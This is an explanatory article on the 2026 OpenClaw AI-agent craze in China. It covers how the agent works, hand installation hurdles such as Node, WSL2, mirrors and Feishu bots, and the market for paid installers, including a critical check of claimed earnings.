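# Installing and removing OpenClaw in China in 2026: paid technicians and one-click packages

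## What OpenClaw is and why so many people in China wanted it

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer as well as answer questions. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version in November 2025. By early March 2026 it had become a craze in China, and people who had never written code were queuing outside technology companies to have engineers install it on their laptops. Anyone may read, copy and change its code, and Chinese companies soon built their own versions.

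OpenClaw works with a separate language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which takes in text and produces text. The user picks this model from an AI company. OpenClaw itself is an "agentic harness", the trade term Gordon (2026) uses in *‘Raise a lobster’*. It adds instructions for splitting a goal into smaller jobs, connections to other software, and a memory of what the agent has done so far.

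### One task, from message to result

Suppose the owner of a small online shop is on a train, and her laptop is running at home. From her phone, she messages the agent in Feishu, a workplace chat app from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. She asks it to go through this week's email, find the customers asking for a refund, and put their order numbers and amounts into a spreadsheet.

With a plain chatbot, she would have to open the emails herself, paste them into the chat window for the model to read, and copy its answer into a spreadsheet.

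Feishu is the channel, OpenClaw's term for the chat app through which a user instructs the agent. Her message goes to the gateway, a background process on the laptop that connects the chat apps, the model and the tools. The gateway checks that the laptop's owner has approved the sender, and matches the message to any earlier conversation.

OpenClaw then starts a loop. *Agent loop*, a page of its technical documentation, lists the stages in order: intake of the message, assembly of the context, a call to the model, use of tools, the reply, and storage of the result. In the shop owner's case, the software first gathers her message, the recent conversation, its notes about her and a list of the available tools, and sends them to the model. The model can only return text, so it returns a request to search the inbox for everything since Monday. OpenClaw runs that search on the laptop and sends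 back the results. The model requests a dozen of the emails in full, and OpenClaw fetches them. The model then picks out the refund requests and specifies the rows and columns of a file, which OpenClaw writes. Finally, the model writes a reply to the shop owner, which the gateway delivers to Feishu: the spreadsheet is on the desktop and lists seven customers, one of whom gave no order number.

She could make the job more reliable by adding a skill, a folder of written instructions for one task. A refund skill might state which mailbox to search, which columns the spreadsheet needs, and when the agent should stop and ask her. Users can write their own skills or download other people's from ClawHub, the project's online marketplace.

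### What runs at home and what the user buys

OpenClaw keeps the gateway, the skills, the agent's notes and the transcripts of old conversations in ordinary folders on the user's own machine, according to its reference page. The model usually runs elsewhere, because leading models need far more computing power than a laptop has. Most users rent one over the internet from a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or the Chinese company MiniMax.

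To rent a model, the user enters an API key, a secret code issued by the provider, in OpenClaw's settings. Each request to the model includes the key, and the provider charges the key's owner. Anyone else who obtains the key can make requests at the owner's expense.

Providers measure use in tokens, small units of text that may be a short word, part of a longer one, or one or two Chinese characters. They count both input and output. In the refund example, OpenClaw called the model four times, and each call included the conversation so far and the last tool's output, so a one-sentence request can use many thousands of tokens. Many first-time users seem to have missed that running a free program can cost money in this way.

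OpenClaw's FAQ mentions a local-only option, in which the model also runs on the user's device and all the data can stay there. When Steinberger announced the program under its present name, his slogan was "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." With a rented model, that is true of the program and its files, but the text of the shop's emails still goes to the company that supplies the model.

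The gateway's computer must also stay awake so that the gateway can respond at any hour. The freeCodeCamp guide *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw* lists a machine that stays on among the prerequisites. Some users bought a second computer for this or rented a server.

### From weekend project to foundation

According to Steinberger on the OpenClaw blog, the program began as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay". In November 2025 it became Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude and a lobster's claw, and Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider the name. The software, by then known to users as Clawdbot, became Moltbot on 27 January 2026. That name came from a 5 a.m. session with the project's followers on the chat service Discord and refers to lobsters shedding their shells. On 30 January, this time after a trademark search, Steinberger settled on OpenClaw.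 He kept the lobster as the mascot, which is the only reason lobsters appear in the Chinese story.

The project's following grew very fast during these weeks on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. GitHub users can give a project a star, which is roughly a public bookmark. OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars when it took its final name. Willison (2026) counted 196,000 stars and 600 contributors on 15 February, less than three months after the first entry in the code's history on 25 November. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars. Anyone with a GitHub account can give a star with one click, so these counts indicate how much attention programmers around the world were paying, but not how many people were running the agent, in China or anywhere else.

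On 14 February Steinberger announced on his website that he was joining OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and remain open and independent. He wrote that he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company, but that he had already spent 13 years building a company and did not want to do it again. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) quotes a post from the next day in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised continued support for the project. The foundation was only a plan at that point. According to a later OpenClaw announcement, it is now an American non-profit with paid staff, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions.

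The move to OpenAI changed little in practice for users in China, because the code was already public and its licence let anyone reuse it. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) does place Chinese cloud companies' rush to make their own versions after Steinberger's announcement, though some had started earlier.

### How it reached the Chinese public

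The first Chinese users were programmers. Sinica Podcast's *Our phrase of the week is* dates the agent's arrival in China to January 2026. Caixin's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) reported that by then the cloud division of Tencent, which owns the chat app WeChat, had spent weeks preparing a simpler way to install it. The audience widened in February, as Chinese social media filled with promises that ordinary people could now have an agent do their work and grow their businesses. After the mid-February Lunar New Year holiday, Feishu saw a surge in users. It had been quick to work with OpenClaw, which mattered a lot because China blocks WhatsApp and Telegram, two of the channels foreign users relied on.

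During the craze, the popular slang for installing and training OpenClaw or a similar agent was "raising a lobster" (养龙虾, *yǎng lóngxiā*). Chinese speakers use the same verb for keeping animals and bringing up children. It suits the software because an agent needs a machine to run on, a steady supply of tokens and a lot of patient instruction before it becomes useful. Users also called the monthly server fee the lobster's rent.

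On Friday 6 March, nearly 1,000 people lined up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where the company's engineers were installing OpenClaw for free. Sinica Podcast describes developers and AI enthusiasts in the queue, while Gordon describes students, retirees and office workers. Both are probably right, and the mixture marks this as the week the craze spread beyond programmers. Five days later, people queued outside the Beijing headquarters of the search company Baidu. The crowds are good evidence that people wanted the agent, but weaker evidence of how many did, because Tencent and Baidu staged these events to promote their own services, and footage of the queues then became advertising for the next events.

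Token counts are also hard to interpret as a measure of the craze. Global Voices credits lobster fever with lifting the token use of Chinese models above that of American ones from March. Gordon, citing the bank HSBC, says Chinese models overtook American ones in early February, counting only the nine most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent models. If the earlier date is right, the change on OpenRouter came a month before the Shenzhen queue, so retirees with new laptops could hardly have caused it.

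### What people hoped to get

Some of the appeal was practical. *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* describes a class run by the AI company Zhipu, where a 60-year-old explained that OpenClaw "can actually help you accomplish many practical things". The software also attracted retirees looking for a side income. Enthusiasts on social media went further, promising an agent that would follow instructions in everyday language to edit video, answer customers, grade students' homework and trade stocks around the clock. OpenClaw could easily handle the shop owner's spreadsheet, but a beginner couldn't count on it to make money trading stocks unattended. Realistic and unrealistic claims like these circulated together.

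The low price of Chinese models also helped. Caixin published figures from Yang Fangxian, founder of the company 53AI, who put the cost of two OpenClaw tasks at about 1 yuan (14 US cents) with a Chinese model and $9 with a foreign one. Other tasks would give a different ratio, but the gap is about sixtyfold, so Chinese models would still be cheaper even if his estimate were far off. The difference matters more to a beginner who expects to fail several times before anything works than to an expert.

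Fear also drove people to install OpenClaw. Influencers told their followers that agents would replace ordinary apps and that they should get in before it was too late. In a Weibo post translated by Global Voices, the technology blogger Yuan Guoxing wrote that people who installed OpenClaw worried that they could not afford to keep it, while those without it worried about falling behind. Even state-funded media found the excitement overblown and tried to calm it, because the marketing was feeding a widespread fear that anyone who failed to master agents would drop out of the job market. That fear probably explains more of the March rush than any particular task does. People who wanted help with refunds could wait until the software got easier, but those who expected to lose their jobs to somebody with an agent wanted one right away, whether or not they had a use for it.

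People spent money because of these hopes. The Mac Mini, a small Apple desktop computer that can stay on day and night, sold out in shops in some cities, and online sellers sold tens of thousands of OpenClaw textbooks within a month.

Local governments also offered incentives, mostly to businesses. In Shenzhen, the Longgang District government's ten-point draft, *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, offered subsidies to platforms that opened "lobster service zones" with free installation, and up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) for useful contributions to the software. It also offered equity investments of up to 10 million yuan in promising one-person companies, which some press reports wrongly described as grants. *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project* (Cang, 2026) reported that the zone, in the eastern city of Wuxi, published 12 draft measures on 9 March, with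 up to 5 million yuan for a single project, as well as rent-free offices and a living subsidy for first-time founders.

Of all this, only the free installation would have been much use to the people in the queues. OpenClaw itself cost nothing, but its makers had written it for people like themselves, and its documentation still names developers, power users and teams as its audience. The same page lists a newcomer's requirements as a supporting program called Node, an API key and five minutes. Five minutes may be fair for someone who types commands into a computer every day, but most of the people who wanted OpenClaw in March 2026 had never typed one and didn't know what an API key was or where to get one. In the post about his move to OpenAI, Steinberger said his next mission was to build an agent "that even my mum can use", which he thought would need much broader changes and a lot more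 work on safety. Chinese users did not wait for it, and by the middle of March engineers were charging 500 yuan (about $72) to visit users and install OpenClaw.

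## Installing the original by hand

In February and March 2026, installing OpenClaw without help meant typing commands into a terminal window. The 11 February version of the official guide, OpenClaw's *Getting Started* (2026), covers installation through to a first conversation in four commands and a set of menus. Programmers needed little more, but beginners got stuck between the commands, where they had to tell harmless warnings from real errors.

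### Node and the program itself

OpenClaw needs a supporting program, or runtime, called Node.js (Node for short). In February, OpenClaw required Node version 22 or newer. Typing `node --version` in the terminal showed the installed version. Anything below 22 had to be upgraded, and "command not found" meant the terminal could not find Node. By 15 March, OpenClaw recommended Node 24 and supported older versions only from 22.16 up, so a laptop with v22.14 met the requirement in February but not a month later.

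Most newcomers would have used the install script to get OpenClaw itself. The script is a single line that downloads a small program from the project's website and runs it immediately. According to OpenClaw's *Install*, it looks for Node, adds it if it is missing, installs OpenClaw and starts the setup menus. People who already had Node could instead type `npm install -g openclaw@latest`, the command in OpenClaw's February quick start. npm is Node's tool for downloading packages of code from a public catalogue. The script saves beginners some work, but it also gets them used to pasting a line from a website and running whatever it downloads.

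If the installation had worked, `openclaw --version` printed a number such as 2026.3.2, which begins with the year and month of the release. In one especially confusing failure, the installation finished without errors, but the terminal could not find `openclaw`. A terminal searches only the folders on a list called the PATH, and npm sometimes puts new programs in a folder that isn't on it. Adding the folder to the list fixes this, and OpenClaw's *Node.js* (2026) includes instructions for PATH problems. A beginner who had never heard of the PATH was more likely to reinstall everything and get the same result.

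### The setup menus and the model

The command `openclaw onboard --install-daemon` opened the onboarding wizard, a series of text menus. A Chinese user's notes from March, *安装OpenClaw* ("Installing OpenClaw"), list the prompts in order. The user first accepts that the software is meant for one person and that sharing it requires extra protection, then picks a quick or a full setup. Menus follow for the model, the channel, the skills and "hooks", small scripts triggered by particular events. The note-taker skipped nearly all of them and still reached the message "Onboarding complete".

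That message therefore did not prove that the agent worked. The writer had skipped choosing a model, so the settings kept the default, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Without an Anthropic key, the gateway would start normally, but the agent could not answer anything.

The quick setup used sensible network settings. As OpenClaw described it in March, the gateway accepted connections only from the same computer, on port 18789 (a port is a number that directs a connection to one program). The wizard also generated a random access code for the gateway. OpenClaw calls this code a token, but it is a password, unrelated to the tokens that model providers bill for.

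To connect a model, the user needed an account with a provider, usually with some credit, and an API key to paste into the wizard. An earlier version of the same OpenClaw page recommended an Anthropic key, with OpenAI or a "custom provider" as alternatives. It also recommended a key for the search engine Brave. Without that key, the agent could open a web page at a known address but could not use the built-in web search. A mistyped key, an account with no credit and a misspelled model name can all look the same in the chat window. The quickest way to tell them apart is `openclaw logs --follow`, which prints the gateway's activity as it happens.

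### The background service and the channel

The onboarding command's `--install-daemon` flag registers the gateway as a background service, so the operating system starts it and keeps it running after the user closes the terminal. Without the service, the gateway runs in the terminal window and stops when the window closes. The command `openclaw gateway status` shows whether the service is running.

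On a rented Linux server, the service can stop when the user logs out, unless the user first enables a setting called lingering. *安装OpenClaw* also reports the error "Runtime: unknown" on a Tencent Cloud server, and attributes it to opening the server through Tencent's password-free browser console, which does not create a full login. The error message did not mention the console. Connecting through SSH, the standard method of remote login, solved the problem.

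The last step was to connect a channel. OpenClaw's quick start used WhatsApp, which the user linked with `openclaw channels login`. The user could have a first conversation without a channel, because the gateway also provides a chat page in the browser. *Getting Started* recommended that page as the fastest way to begin.

### Checking that it works

The command `openclaw dashboard` opens this page, the Control UI, at an address that only the same computer can reach. *Getting Started* correctly treats a loaded page as the sign that the gateway is ready, but the page can load without a working model, so the user should also type a message there. An answer confirms that the model and its key work, and a reply in the chat app then confirms that the channel works. If the agent answers in the browser but not on the phone, the key is fine and the problem is in the channel.

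The dashboard can also show the error "pairing required", according to *OpenClaw Docker*, a set of notes on running the agent inside Docker, which keeps software in a separate container. The gateway treats a new browser as an unknown device, so the owner has to list the waiting devices in the terminal and approve the right one. For other faults, the command `openclaw doctor` examines the installation and suggests repairs.

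For safety, the dashboard opened by default only on the server itself, which was a problem for people using a rented server from another computer. *安装OpenClaw* solves this by letting the gateway accept connections from any address and by switching off the device check with a setting whose name begins with "dangerously". It also turns off the approval step before the agent runs commands, but warns readers to keep that step on public or shared machines. A reader who copied every block of settings in order would have had a far less protected agent than the one the wizard had installed.

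### Windows

OpenClaw had no ordinary Windows installer in early 2026, but it offered a version of its install script for PowerShell, the Windows terminal. OpenClaw's *Windows (WSL2)* (2026) recommended running the agent under WSL2, a Microsoft feature that runs a complete Linux system inside Windows. It said that Node, the other tools and the skills all behave more predictably on Linux, and warned that native Windows "might be trickier".

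To set up WSL2, the user opens PowerShell as an administrator, runs `wsl --install` and restarts the computer. The user then chooses a username and password for the new Linux system. On some laptops the installation fails because hardware support for virtual machines is off, and the user has to turn it on in the firmware settings that appear before Windows starts.

Linux also needs systemd, the component that manages its background services. OpenClaw's *Windows*, a fuller version of the page from May, explains how to enable it. The user writes a two-line settings file in Linux, shuts Linux down from PowerShell, reopens it and checks with `systemctl --user status`. The user then installs OpenClaw inside Linux. From then on, the user has two terminals that look alike but accept different commands, and a copy of Node installed in Windows does not meet the requirement in Linux.

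Restarting the computer could also stop OpenClaw, because Linux does not start automatically with Windows. The May instructions include three more settings for users who want the gateway to run before anyone signs in. By then the native Windows version could handle the basic commands and the gateway, but OpenClaw still recommended WSL2 and had no Windows app. Chinese guides did not necessarily help Windows users. The Shanghai University of Finance and Economics published one on 14 February, *火爆全网的大龙虾* ("The big lobster that's all over the internet"), whose title promises a working agent in ten minutes. Its writer says that Windows seems to be supported, but admits to not having tried it and invites interested readers to do so.

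### What was different in China

The install script, the npm catalogue and the source code on GitHub are hosted outside China, and connections to them from inside the country are often slow or fail. The progress line stops for minutes, then the user sees a timeout or a "connection reset" error. OpenClaw's Windows page suggests using another network, a VPN or a proxy if the network blocks GitHub. Chinese guides rely more on mirrors, which are copies of a download catalogue on servers inside China. SUFE's installation command is the usual npm command plus an option to download from npmmirror, a Chinese mirror.

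But each mirror covers only one catalogue. *OpenClaw 零障碍安装* (2026) ("Installing OpenClaw with zero obstacles"), a guide from May, sets up a mirror for the programming language Rust, uses Rust to install a tool that manages versions of Node, and then points that tool at another mirror, from Alibaba Cloud. Someone comfortable with Linux could follow this careful way around a bad connection, but the people queuing outside Tencent would have found it harder than OpenClaw itself.

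Replacing the model was easier. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in mainland China, which ruled out the recommended key, but OpenClaw works with any model that accepts requests in a format it supports. SUFE suggests DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, ByteDance's Volcengine or Zhipu's GLM, and mentions that new Zhipu accounts came with 20 million free tokens. Many Chinese providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the user could choose "custom provider" and enter the provider's address, the key and the model's name.

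*安装OpenClaw* shows how to add a Qwen model by editing OpenClaw's settings file. The entry gives the model's name, which must match the provider's spelling exactly, and specifies how much text the model can take in and return and whether it accepts images. One missing comma or bracket in such a file can stop the program from reading its settings.

The chat app took the most work to replace. With WhatsApp, users link an account they already have. Feishu requires them to register as the developer of a small app, give that app a bot, and connect the bot to OpenClaw. DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app, and QQ, Tencent's older chat service, also require users to register a bot and copy its credentials.

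### A Windows laptop, a Chinese model and a Feishu bot

Suppose the owner of the small online shop, who has a Windows laptop, wants the agent that sorted her refunds. She sets up WSL2 and systemd, then installs Node inside Linux and OpenClaw through the npm mirror. She opens an account on Zhipu's website, creates an API key and pastes it into a document for later.

Then she goes to Feishu's developer site and creates an app. The site gives her an App ID and an App Secret, which work like a username and password for the bot. She pastes in a list of permissions, turns on the bot and gives it a name. She has to leave the Feishu setup half finished because the next setting depends on OpenClaw.

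Back in the terminal, she runs the wizard, enters Zhipu as a custom provider and skips the channel setup. She sends a test message in the dashboard, and the model replies. Next she runs `openclaw channels add`. Bit-Brick and LCKFB, which make small computer boards, published walk-throughs of this stage for their customers. In Bit-Brick's version, from late February, she makes at least eleven menu choices and pastes in the App ID and App Secret. One of the choices downloads the Feishu plugin from npm, so a bad connection can stop her again.

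With the gateway running, she returns to Feishu to set up event subscription, the setting that makes Feishu pass messages to the bot. She picks "long connection", so her laptop contacts Feishu and keeps the connection open, and the laptop does not need a public address. She also adds the event for incoming messages. If the gateway is off or has no Feishu channel yet, the setting may not save. OpenClaw printed a warning about this on 2 March, and Alibaba Cloud marks the correct order as important in its instructions. According to a Chinese handbook chapter, *7.2 飞书专项接入指南* ("Guide to connecting Feishu"), many beginners fail at this point. The chapter gives no figures, and its test installation had no Feishu channel, but the claim is believable because the order is easy to get wrong.

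She still has to create a version of her app, submit it and publish it. The administrator of her Feishu organisation must approve it, but this usually happens automatically. LCKFB's walk-through describes how the bot answers her first message with a pairing code, which she approves back in the terminal. Her next message should get a proper reply.

| What she needs | Number | Details |
|---|---|---|
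| Online accounts | 2 | Zhipu for the model, Feishu for the bot |
| Accounts on the laptop | 2 | A Windows administrator account, a new Linux account |
| Credentials from websites | 3 | Zhipu API key, Feishu App ID, Feishu App Secret |
| Codes from OpenClaw | 2 | The gateway's access code, the pairing code |
| Feishu permissions | 26 | 23 for the app, 3 for the user |

Brave search would add another account and another key. The permissions in the table come from SUFE's list, which the shop owner can paste in as one block. They let the bot read and send messages, but they also cover documents, spreadsheets, the organisation's wiki and, judging by one name, files from its personnel system. A bot that only chats needs very few of them, but she can't easily tell which ones she could delete. A missing permission can leave the bot silent, so she has a good reason to grant them all.

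If the bot still doesn't reply, she can check OpenClaw's February list of causes: an unpublished app, a missing event, a long connection that is off, incomplete permissions or a stopped gateway. In a group chat, she must also have added the bot to the group and mentioned it by name. Each item is quick to check, but the list covers two systems, and she would have to know to check both. SUFE's ten minutes might be enough for someone who had done it before, but an afternoon seems more realistic for a first attempt on Windows. Many people paid a technician instead.

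### What became easier later in 2026

The official Chinese mirror helped users with a working agent find skills faster, but those whose npm download had timed out still needed the older mirrors. TechNode's *OpenClaw launches official China mirror with infrastructure support from ByteDance* (2026) reported that it opened on 1 April as a local copy of ClawHub, the marketplace for skills. ByteDance supplied the infrastructure but did not promise that the site would stay available. A day later, Caixin's *ByteDance’s Volcengine Powers AI Growth with OpenClaw Partnership* (2026) wrote that Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud unit, was planning to help build the mirror, so the first version may have been fairly basic.

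From version 2026.4.25, OpenClaw's setup could display a QR code that created the Feishu bot automatically, so the shop owner would no longer have had to copy the App ID and App Secret. This was a smaller change, but it probably saved Chinese users more time. According to the Chinese instructions, the mainland Feishu app sometimes doesn't react to the code, and the user then has to use the manual method.

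OpenClaw 2.0 followed on 30 August (Bangkila, 2026, *OpenClaw 2.0*). According to OpenClaw's announcement, the team set out to simplify installation and rebuild the browser page, but ended up reworking almost everything. The release took nearly seven weeks and included more than 16,000 sets of code changes from 933 contributors. Setup now begins by searching the computer for AI access the user already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an API key or a locally stored model. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* adds that the software sends the chosen model a real request before saving it, so users find out about a dead key during the guided setup rather than later, when the chat doesn't respond. Once the agent is running, users can change most other settings by talking to it.

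By late November, the procedure in OpenClaw's *Getting started* had been reduced to running one command, `npx openclaw@latest`, choosing quick start, and answering a question about running in the background. This assumes the user already has a recent version of Node and a working login or key. Much of the automatic search is for ChatGPT and Claude accounts, which few people in mainland China have. If it finds nothing usable, the user goes through manual setup as before. The same page recommends Telegram as the fastest channel to connect from a phone, but that doesn't help users in mainland China.

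Gateway problems continued with the new version. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) cites some users who reported smooth upgrades and others who reported broken gateways, lost automations and models that no longer accepted their credentials. The technology site TechSpot had found complaints through July about gateways that failed to start after earlier updates. A person who had paid someone to install the agent in March could therefore need help again in September just to keep it up to date.

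Reviewers' main safety objection concerned the sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can run commands without reaching the rest of the computer. TechSpot noted that sandboxing "remains off by default." *OpenClaw 2.0 Makes Installation Easy* praises the new setup but tells readers to turn on the sandbox themselves during the first week. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) points out that users still have to protect their installations from the open internet.

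OpenClaw did tighten other defaults. According to Help Net Security, setup now stops a network installation that would leave the agent reachable without a password, which is close to the mistake that *安装OpenClaw* taught its readers to make. Leaving the sandbox off also has a practical benefit, since a confined agent could not save the shop owner's spreadsheet to her desktop until she gave it access to that folder. The objection is still strong, though. An experienced user can weigh that trade-off and change the setting, but the easier setup was for people who have never heard of a sandbox, and they will mostly keep the defaults.

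## Paying someone to install it

In the first week of March 2026, beginners who had given up on installing OpenClaw through the terminal could pay someone to do it. Remote help started at about 50 yuan ($7), while a home visit usually cost 500 yuan. Demand had been building since late January, when downloads of OpenClaw from Chinese internet addresses began to climb steeply. According to City News Service's *AI Agent Tool Goes Viral in China, Sparks US$36,000 Installation Boom* (2026), the project's Chinese documentation was by then getting more daily views than any other non-English version. Many people who hired a technician had probably tried the instructions first.

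### The kinds of help on offer

Written guides are free. On 9 March the website of 53AI carried a guide to OpenClaw on Windows by a blogger who writes as Wuzhu (五竹). It covers everything from the prerequisites to removal, including the Feishu bot, and the blogger reports finishing in under 20 minutes. However, Wuzhu gave a single instruction to Kiro, an AI coding tool, which did the installation and then drafted the guide. Readers without such a tool had to enter the commands by hand, so the 20-minute figure was little help in estimating how long they would need.

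The cheapest paid help was remote installation, in which the customer runs a program that lets the seller control the customer's computer from elsewhere. *花500元安装的“龙虾”，有人已经花199元卸载了* (2026) ("Some have already paid 199 yuan to remove the 'lobster' they paid 500 to install"), an article in the *Guiyang Evening News*, reports that one customer who bought a remote installation from an online shop got a call from an anti-fraud centre five minutes after the job was done. Telephone fraudsters use the same method, which may explain the call.

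For more money, the installer came to the customer's home or office. Several sellers told Hao (2026), for the Blue Whale News report *OpenClaw has become popular, and the first to make money*, that a visit took more than two hours and included installation, getting the model to work, and hands-on teaching. Because so many people offered the same service, sellers competed on extras. Some guaranteed that the customer would learn to use the agent, others promised free help at any hour, and one offered to cook a home-style meal.

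People could also learn in a group. *Building AI bots becomes the latest viral craze in China* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports from a bring-your-own-laptop evening at a rooftop bar in Beijing, where drinks were free and there was standing room only. Other events charged for entry, and promoters at the larger ones sold places in "training camps". Group events suited people who wanted to understand the agent, but a customer who just wanted it running could pay for an evening and go home with the setup still unfinished.

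The last option was to buy a computer with OpenClaw already on it. Li Gong sold refurbished Macs with the agent installed. A separate machine makes some sense because it keeps the agent away from the owner's files, but the seller has created the accounts and passwords before the buyer sees it. A report by Wang Yuchan and Zhou Xinyu of the technology outlet 36Kr, published in translation by KrASIA, describes promoters at Shenzhen events selling OpenClaw computers that would supposedly pay for themselves within six months. That claim was far-fetched, because a computer running an agent earns nothing unless its owner has profitable work for it to do.

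### What it cost

Several sources collected prices from Xianyu, Taobao (a shopping site) and Xiaohongshu (a social network where many installers advertised). They include Hao, City News Service, KrASIA, the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly, the newsletter China Innovation Watch and Xiong's *Raising Claws*. All dates in the table are from 2026.

| Service | Price in yuan | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
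| Remote installation | 50–100 | Hao | 5 March |
| Remote installation | About 300 | City News Service | 5 March |
| Remote installation | 100–200 | Xiong | About 6 March |
| Remote installation | 50–100 | Xinmin Weekly | 23 March |
| Remote installation | 100–500 | China Innovation Watch | Undated |
| Visit | 300–800, most often 500 | Hao | 5 March |
| Visit | 500 | City News Service | 5 March |
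| Visit | 500 and up | Xiong | About 6 March |
| Visit | 300–800, most often 500 | Xinmin Weekly | 23 March |
| Visit, basic package | 500 | KrASIA | Late March |
| Setting up one skill | Up to 2,000 | KrASIA | Late March |
| Entry to a deployment session or meetup | 200–500 | KrASIA | Late March |
| Training camp | 99 | KrASIA | Late March |

The news site Sixth Tone reported a wider price range for installation, from 100 to 1,500 yuan. City News Service also found sessions costing up to 1,000 yuan that included tutorials and troubleshooting.

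The sources agree well on 500 yuan for a visit, but not all the reports in the table appear to be independent. Xinmin Weekly gives exactly the same figures as Hao, including the most common price, and describes the same search for "lobster/OpenClaw" installers. It probably took the numbers from the earlier report, so they are poor evidence that prices held steady until 23 March.

Prices for remote installation vary much more, partly because sellers used the same name for different services. The 300-yuan figure comes from posts that advertised round-the-clock setup and debugging. For 50 yuan, a customer presumably got little more than the commands.

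Skills could cost far more than the installation. A price of 2,000 yuan for one skill seems high when hundreds were free to download, but it could be reasonable if the installer studied the customer's work, wrote the instructions and connected the necessary accounts. KrASIA heard of a customer who paid 800 yuan for a home installation that was supposed to include common skills. The installer copied the skills onto the computer but didn't add the customer's API key or the other credentials the skills needed, so none of them worked.

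Companies could lose money by adopting OpenClaw early. Da Tan, the pseudonym of an entrepreneur who runs a paid online community, told 36Kr about a firm that spent more than 10,000 yuan, or roughly 2,000 yuan per person, on OpenClaw connected to Feishu for five or six employees. Less than half a month later, Feishu offered OpenClaw "digital employees" for 9.9 yuan on an official live stream.

### Who did the installing

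The largest installation business on record belonged to Feng Qingyang, a programmer in Beijing. MIT Technology Review reported that he listed the service on Xianyu in January and later handled 7,000 orders at about 248 yuan each. He offered three tiers of service and eventually employed more than 100 people.

Multiplying the orders by the average price gives gross revenue of 1,736,000 yuan, or about $250,000. That works out to an average of 70 orders and 17,360 yuan per worker. The figures don't show how much Feng kept after wages for the 100 workers and any fees and advertising. Seventy installations per person over several weeks is manageable, especially if many were remote, as the average price of 248 yuan suggests. The figures are therefore consistent with each other, but that doesn't prove they are accurate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment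 Engine* repeats the order and staff numbers as an example of how fast China takes up new technology, but it adds no evidence of its own.

Most sellers worked on a much smaller scale. Xie Manrui made 600 yuan in an afternoon, a little more than the usual price of one visit. A Xiaohongshu blogger called Xika Wants Freedom first installed OpenClaw for herself and posted about it on her company's internal network, where colleagues started asking for help. When she advertised publicly, she got her first inquiries the same evening, and more than 30 on her busiest day. She told Hao that visits were physically tiring and that she turned some people down.

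Firms that had previously repaired computers and maintained networks soon became middlemen. They recruited installers on social media, gathered them in group chats and handed out orders. They advertised for people with some skill at explaining things, which fits a service that was half teaching. Orders came from Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and also from Suzhou, Wuhan, Xi'an and Chengdu. Customers who ordered through a middleman had no obvious way to tell who would come or what that person knew.

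The blogger Kha'Zix paid 499 yuan for an installation visit to test the trade. City News Service describes a 499-yuan visit to an unnamed customer in Beijing, probably the same visit. The installer had worked in operations at an internet company and had no technical background. He had seen other people's posts about installing OpenClaw, started offering the service himself, and was getting several orders a day. He installed the agent and linked it to Feishu and GitHub, and the price included a month of tokens.

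That was a fairly complete job for 499 yuan, because it included the awkward Feishu connection. Someone who has made that connection twenty times can do it reliably without being a programmer. But when something unexpected goes wrong, or the customer asks whether a setting is safe, an installer who learned the job from other people's posts may know no more than the customer does.

### Did someone earn 260,000 yuan in a few days?

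The most widely repeated story about the trade was that an installer had made 260,000 yuan (about $36,000) in a few days. City News Service put the sum in its headline and cited the *Metropolis Daily* as its source. Its first paragraph says "some users" claimed to have earned as much as that, but the article later attributes the claim to one user, who said the money came from "installing Lobster". Xinmin Weekly attributes it to an unnamed internet user. Both publications offer only the person's own word as evidence, with no name, order history or payment record.

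The sum is also implausible for one person. At 500 yuan a visit, earning 260,000 yuan would take 520 visits. If each took two hours, as Hao's sellers said, that would be 1,040 hours of work, or 130 eight-hour days, before any travel. Remote work would require even more jobs, 2,600 at 100 yuan each or 867 at 300. At the rate Xie Manrui earned in one afternoon, it would take 433 afternoons.

A team of 100 people could have made 260,000 yuan in a few days, since that is about 1,050 orders at Feng's average price. The user may also have been counting sales of computers or courses, or a middleman's whole turnover before paying the installers. Any of these would make the figure possible, but a person with a laptop and some free evenings could not expect to earn that much. The difference mattered because posts about the money drew new installers into the trade. The story was also useful to anyone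 selling courses on how to become an installer.

Sales counts on shopping sites are better evidence that the trade was real. Hao found several online shops showing more than 1,000 sales each, and China Innovation Watch, citing the technology outlet TMTPost, reports over 1,000 orders for the top Taobao shop. At 100 yuan an order, 1,000 sales would bring in 100,000 yuan, which is good money for a small shop but well below the famous figure.

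### Who the customers were

The installer who charged 499 yuan for a house call said most of his clients worked in film, media, finance or technology and wanted to speed up routine work. A-Cong, a technology entrepreneur in Hangzhou who also made house calls, told 36Kr that he got three clients in two days. They worked in e-commerce, online media and stock trading, and none had a technical background. Most of the two men's clients were office workers and small-business people who did a lot of repetitive work on a computer.

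Some customers knew what they wanted. One installer's client, who worked in foreign trade, used the agent to find influential people on social media and LinkedIn and to compile possible business leads. *OpenClaw AI Mania in China* lists similar uses among Chinese consumers more generally, including automatic replies, following industry news, editing video and finding products for cross-border trade. In Hao's report, the customers with clear needs were cross-border sellers and people who ran their own media accounts.

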